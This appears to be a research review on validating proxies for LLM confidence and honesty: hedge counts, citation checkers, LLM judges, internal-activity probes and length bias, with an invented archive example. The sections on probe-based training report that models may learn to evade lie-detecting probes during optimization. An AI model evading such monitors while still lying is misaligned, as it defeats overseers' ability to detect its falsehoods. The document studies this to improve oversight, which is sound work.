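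Human readers made much better calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from a version trained for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. The benefit carried over to writing biographies, which the model had not been trained to do. Even the first-stage model was more accurate there than the one trained for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first-stage model making less precise claims.

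The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the results may not hold for someone who comes to the text with strong opinions. The reader model's probabilities also did not have to add up to 100%, so during training a paragraph might have earned a high reward by making several answers look likely at once. Band and colleagues added a penalty for totals other than 100%, and another for moving too far from the first-stage model.

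An LLM judge that rates how sure a text sounds is a cheaper substitute for human raters. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratings of short answers correlated at 0.884 with combined human ratings. That is far above the 0.55 for hedge counts on scientific findings, but the two figures come from different kinds of text, and combining ratings hides disagreement between readers.

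Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score compares such ratings with the model's intrinsic confidence. A score of 0.5 means that the two are unrelated, and *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the best current models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. Rewording answers to match an estimate of confidence can help only if the estimate is good, a limit that Yeh and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

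### When the checker makes mistakes

Checking whether a citation exists, or whether it supports a claim, comes closer to measuring grounding than counting words does. But the checker can also be wrong, so it needs testing too. In Naboulsi's study of invented citations, the database program and the LLM judge together agreed with 96% of 50 hand-made labels, compared with 46% for the program alone.

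That score is less impressive than it looks, because 44 of the 50 citations were real and calling every citation real would have scored 88%. The difference between the two methods comes from four citations. If neither method were better, the same one would come out ahead on all four by chance one time in eight.

Naboulsi then labeled another 150 citations, chosen to include many more fabrications. After weighting to allow for how the sample was chosen, accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for calling everything real. This score is lower than the earlier one, but it is stronger evidence that the checking works, because the gap between it and calling everything real is very unlikely to be due to chance. The checking caught 57 of 73 fabrications. When the judge overruled the program and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45, but when it called one fabricated, it was right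 only 48 times out of 60. Naboulsi did all the labeling alone, so nobody knows how often a second person would have disagreed.

The judge's verdicts also drifted during the run. It labeled 36.9% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated, then 49.1% of the next 7,500 and 49.8% of the last 7,980, although the mix of models and questions hardly changed. It searched less in the middle period, and when its searching later recovered, its verdicts did not return to their earlier pattern.

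Drift that affects every prompt equally makes comparisons between prompts less precise, but drift that affects one prompt more can create a false difference. Naboulsi found no clear sign that the change over time differed between prompts (p = 0.12) or stages of training (p = 0.83), but a related test based on how much the judge searched showed a difference between prompts. When Naboulsi had the judge recheck 500 citations, there was again no clear difference between prompts, but each prompt had only about 62 citations per period. Rechecking a fixed set of labeled citations throughout a run would reveal drift sooner.

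### Reading a model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Probes are appealing because this activity can contain information that is missing from the model's wording. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes research in which fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but probes could still identify which questions the model was able to answer.

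A probe trained on one kind of falsehood may not detect another, though. Naboulsi trained one on 4,026 true and false statements about general facts, using the smaller Tülu model. It separated new statements of the same kind with an AUROC of 0.947. On the model's own citations, its AUROC for detecting fabrications was 0.434, no better than that of probes trained on shuffled labels. A probe trained on citations reached 0.886 on citations from new questions.

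An estimate of question difficulty reached only 0.522, so the citation probe did not simply detect hard questions. The result still doesn't show that the model knows which of its citations are fake. It also comes from only one small model, which Naboulsi ran in compressed form.

*U-Space* builds a measure of uncertainty from a model's internal activity, without labeled answers. It takes lists of words for doubt and certainty and estimates which pattern of activity makes the model more likely to say each word later. Subtracting the certainty patterns from the doubt patterns gives four directions, for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. The score depends on how the activity lines up with these directions when the model finishes reasoning, multiplied by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. Although the measure is built from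 word lists, it can register doubt when the text contains no hedges.

The measure's average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.711 across three models and four sets of questions. Response length alone did almost as well, at 0.686. When the researchers compared only responses of similar length, the AUROC for length fell to 0.524, while their measure's fell only to 0.693, so most of what the measure detects is not length. They warn that it is not "a calibrated safety detector".

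### Can internal measures survive training?

Internal measures can also fail under optimization. A model penalized by a lie-detecting probe could become more honest, or it could keep lying while its internal activity changes so that the probe no longer detects the lies.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or retracting its own false claims. The probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training, so the model in training could not earn a reward by changing its own activity. It could still have learned to write text that produced misleading activity in the frozen copy.

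The complete system produced 58% fewer false claims. Ten percentage points of that reduction came from the model writing more accurately initially, and the rest came from flagging and correcting claims as it wrote. Without these corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not improved by saying less. The probes were also as useful for choosing corrections when applied to the trained model's activity as when applied to the original model's. But Prasad and colleagues caution that with more optimization, the model might learn to evade the probes. They also used the same kind of automated grading to train the probes and to measure the results.

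Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, kept some probes out of training to test whether the model learned to evade the probe it was trained against. They had a small Gemma model write several replies to toxic comments and trained it to prefer the reply that one probe rated least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%. Two probes not used in training still detected toxic replies with an AUROC of 0.938. The experiment used one training run and 100 test comments, so the figures are rough.

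How training uses the probe's score may affect how accurate the probe remains. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz let training adjust the model's activity directly to lower the score, and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate than after ordinary training. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a study in which a probe stayed largely reliable as long as training did not adjust the activity directly. Avoiding direct adjustment may not always be enough. Wehner and Fritz cite one study in which training with a lie detector produced either honesty or evasion depending on the setup, and another in which models learned to evade simple probes during reinforcement learning.

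### Why length can mislead a test

A test can go wrong even if the proxy is fine, because the correctness score may share the proxy's bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight measures of uncertainty using seven ways of judging correctness. Some of the seven compare an answer's wording with a reference answer's, and these tend to mark down long answers even when they are correct. Some uncertainty measures, such as those based on the probability of the whole answer, also give longer answers higher uncertainty scores.

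Together, these biases make long answers look both uncertain and wrong. Using an answer's length as its uncertainty score worked about as well as dedicated uncertainty methods when researchers graded correctness by word overlap, but it ranked last when they used an LLM judge.

To find out which measure to trust, the researchers had four people label each of 450 answers. The judge agreed with each person almost as closely as the people agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.85 (0 is chance agreement). One widely used overlap score, at a common cutoff, had a kappa of zero.

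Santilli and colleagues prove that any shared bias can distort a comparison in this way, and they suggest that LLM judges may share biases with measures based on wording. Llama 3 8B's bias against hedged answers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of a model's answers are hedged, and half of each kind are right. The hedges then have a true AUROC of 0.50. At the rates measured earlier, this judge would accept about 74% of the plain answers and 30% of the hedged ones, so the measured AUROC would be 0.72.

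### Testing a hedge count, step by step

Suppose an archive uses a language model to answer questions about local history, and someone proposes that staff recheck every answer with a hedge. The archive checks the facts in 1,000 answers and finds that 200 are wrong. (The archive and its figures are invented.)

The staff first have to decide what the count should measure. If they want to know how unsure an answer sounds, several people should rate each answer without seeing the count, and the archive should report how closely the raters agree.

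Sentence pairs that differ only in the hedge can then show whether the hedge has an effect. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) makes such pairs by inserting "possibly" or "certainly" into the same statement. If raters find "The bridge possibly opened in 1931" more doubtful than "The bridge opened in 1931", the added word must have caused the difference.

But the archive wants to find errors, so it also has to compare hedges with the facts.

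| Answers | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 short | 12 of 60 (20%) | 54 of 540 (10%) | 0.55 |
| 400 long | 84 of 140 (60%) | 117 of 260 (45%) | 0.58 |
| All 1,000 | 96 of 200 (48%) | 171 of 800 (21%) | 0.63 |

The overall AUROC of 0.63 is higher than that of either group because long answers are more likely to contain both a hedge and an error. Topic could have the same effect if the model hedges and errs more often on medieval history, so the staff should also compare answers within each topic.

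Next, testers should compare the proxy with trivial rules. Calling every answer right would be correct 80% of the time, while treating hedged answers as wrong and the rest as right would be correct only 72.5% of the time. Rechecking every long answer would find 140 errors, compared with 96 for rechecking hedged ones. About 35% of the rechecked answers would be wrong under either rule, so hedging is no better than length for choosing which answers to recheck.

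The archive might then consider an LLM judge that rates how unsure each answer sounds. To test whether the judge detects anything the count misses, the staff should compare wrong and right answers with exactly the same number of hedges, because even a difference of one can distort the result. Naboulsi's simple preference model had almost no preference between answers with equal numbers of citations. But when the numbers could differ by one, it chose the post-trained model's answer in 79% of pairs, because many of those pairs compared an answer with one citation to an answer with none.

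Finally, the archive should repeat the test under each kind of optimization it expects, with new questions and newly checked answers. The results might look like this:

| How the answers were produced | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 48% | 21% | 0.63 |
| Staff keep the least hedged of ten answers | 6% | 2% | 0.52 |
| A prompt tells the model to sound cautious | 95% | 91% | 0.52 |
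| A prompt tells it to hedge only when unsure | 70% | 24% | 0.73 |
| The model trains on visitors' ratings | 12% | 10% | 0.51 |

Given these results, the fourth arrangement is the only one in which the archive could use hedges to choose answers for rechecking, and even then it would have to compare hedges with length again.

At least one measure should play no part in the selection, prompting or training. Fact-checking by hand is a good choice, but a second list of hedges is not, because it would probably miss many of the same expressions of doubt as the first. Response length should also be checked after training. *Drop the Act* (2026), which trained models to stop reasoning for show after settling on an answer, sorted the responses into five groups by length. The improvement appeared in all five, so shorter responses could not explain it.

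### When a simple count is enough

A simple count is reasonable for comparing large collections of text that nobody wrote or selected with the score in mind. It can also reveal sudden changes. If the share of answers without any citation suddenly doubles, someone should read a sample to find out why.

A hand-checked sample can also correct a count for its errors. Suppose a hedge lexicon flags 35% of the articles in an old newspaper. In the sample, it flags 80% of the articles that express doubt and 5% of those that don't. If T is the true share of articles that express doubt, then 0.80T + 0.05(1 − T) = 0.35, so T is 40%.

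The correction works only while those error rates stay the same. If a new editor told reporters to stop writing "perhaps", the lexicon would miss more of the doubt in later articles, and a historian comparing the two periods would need a new hand-checked sample from the later one.
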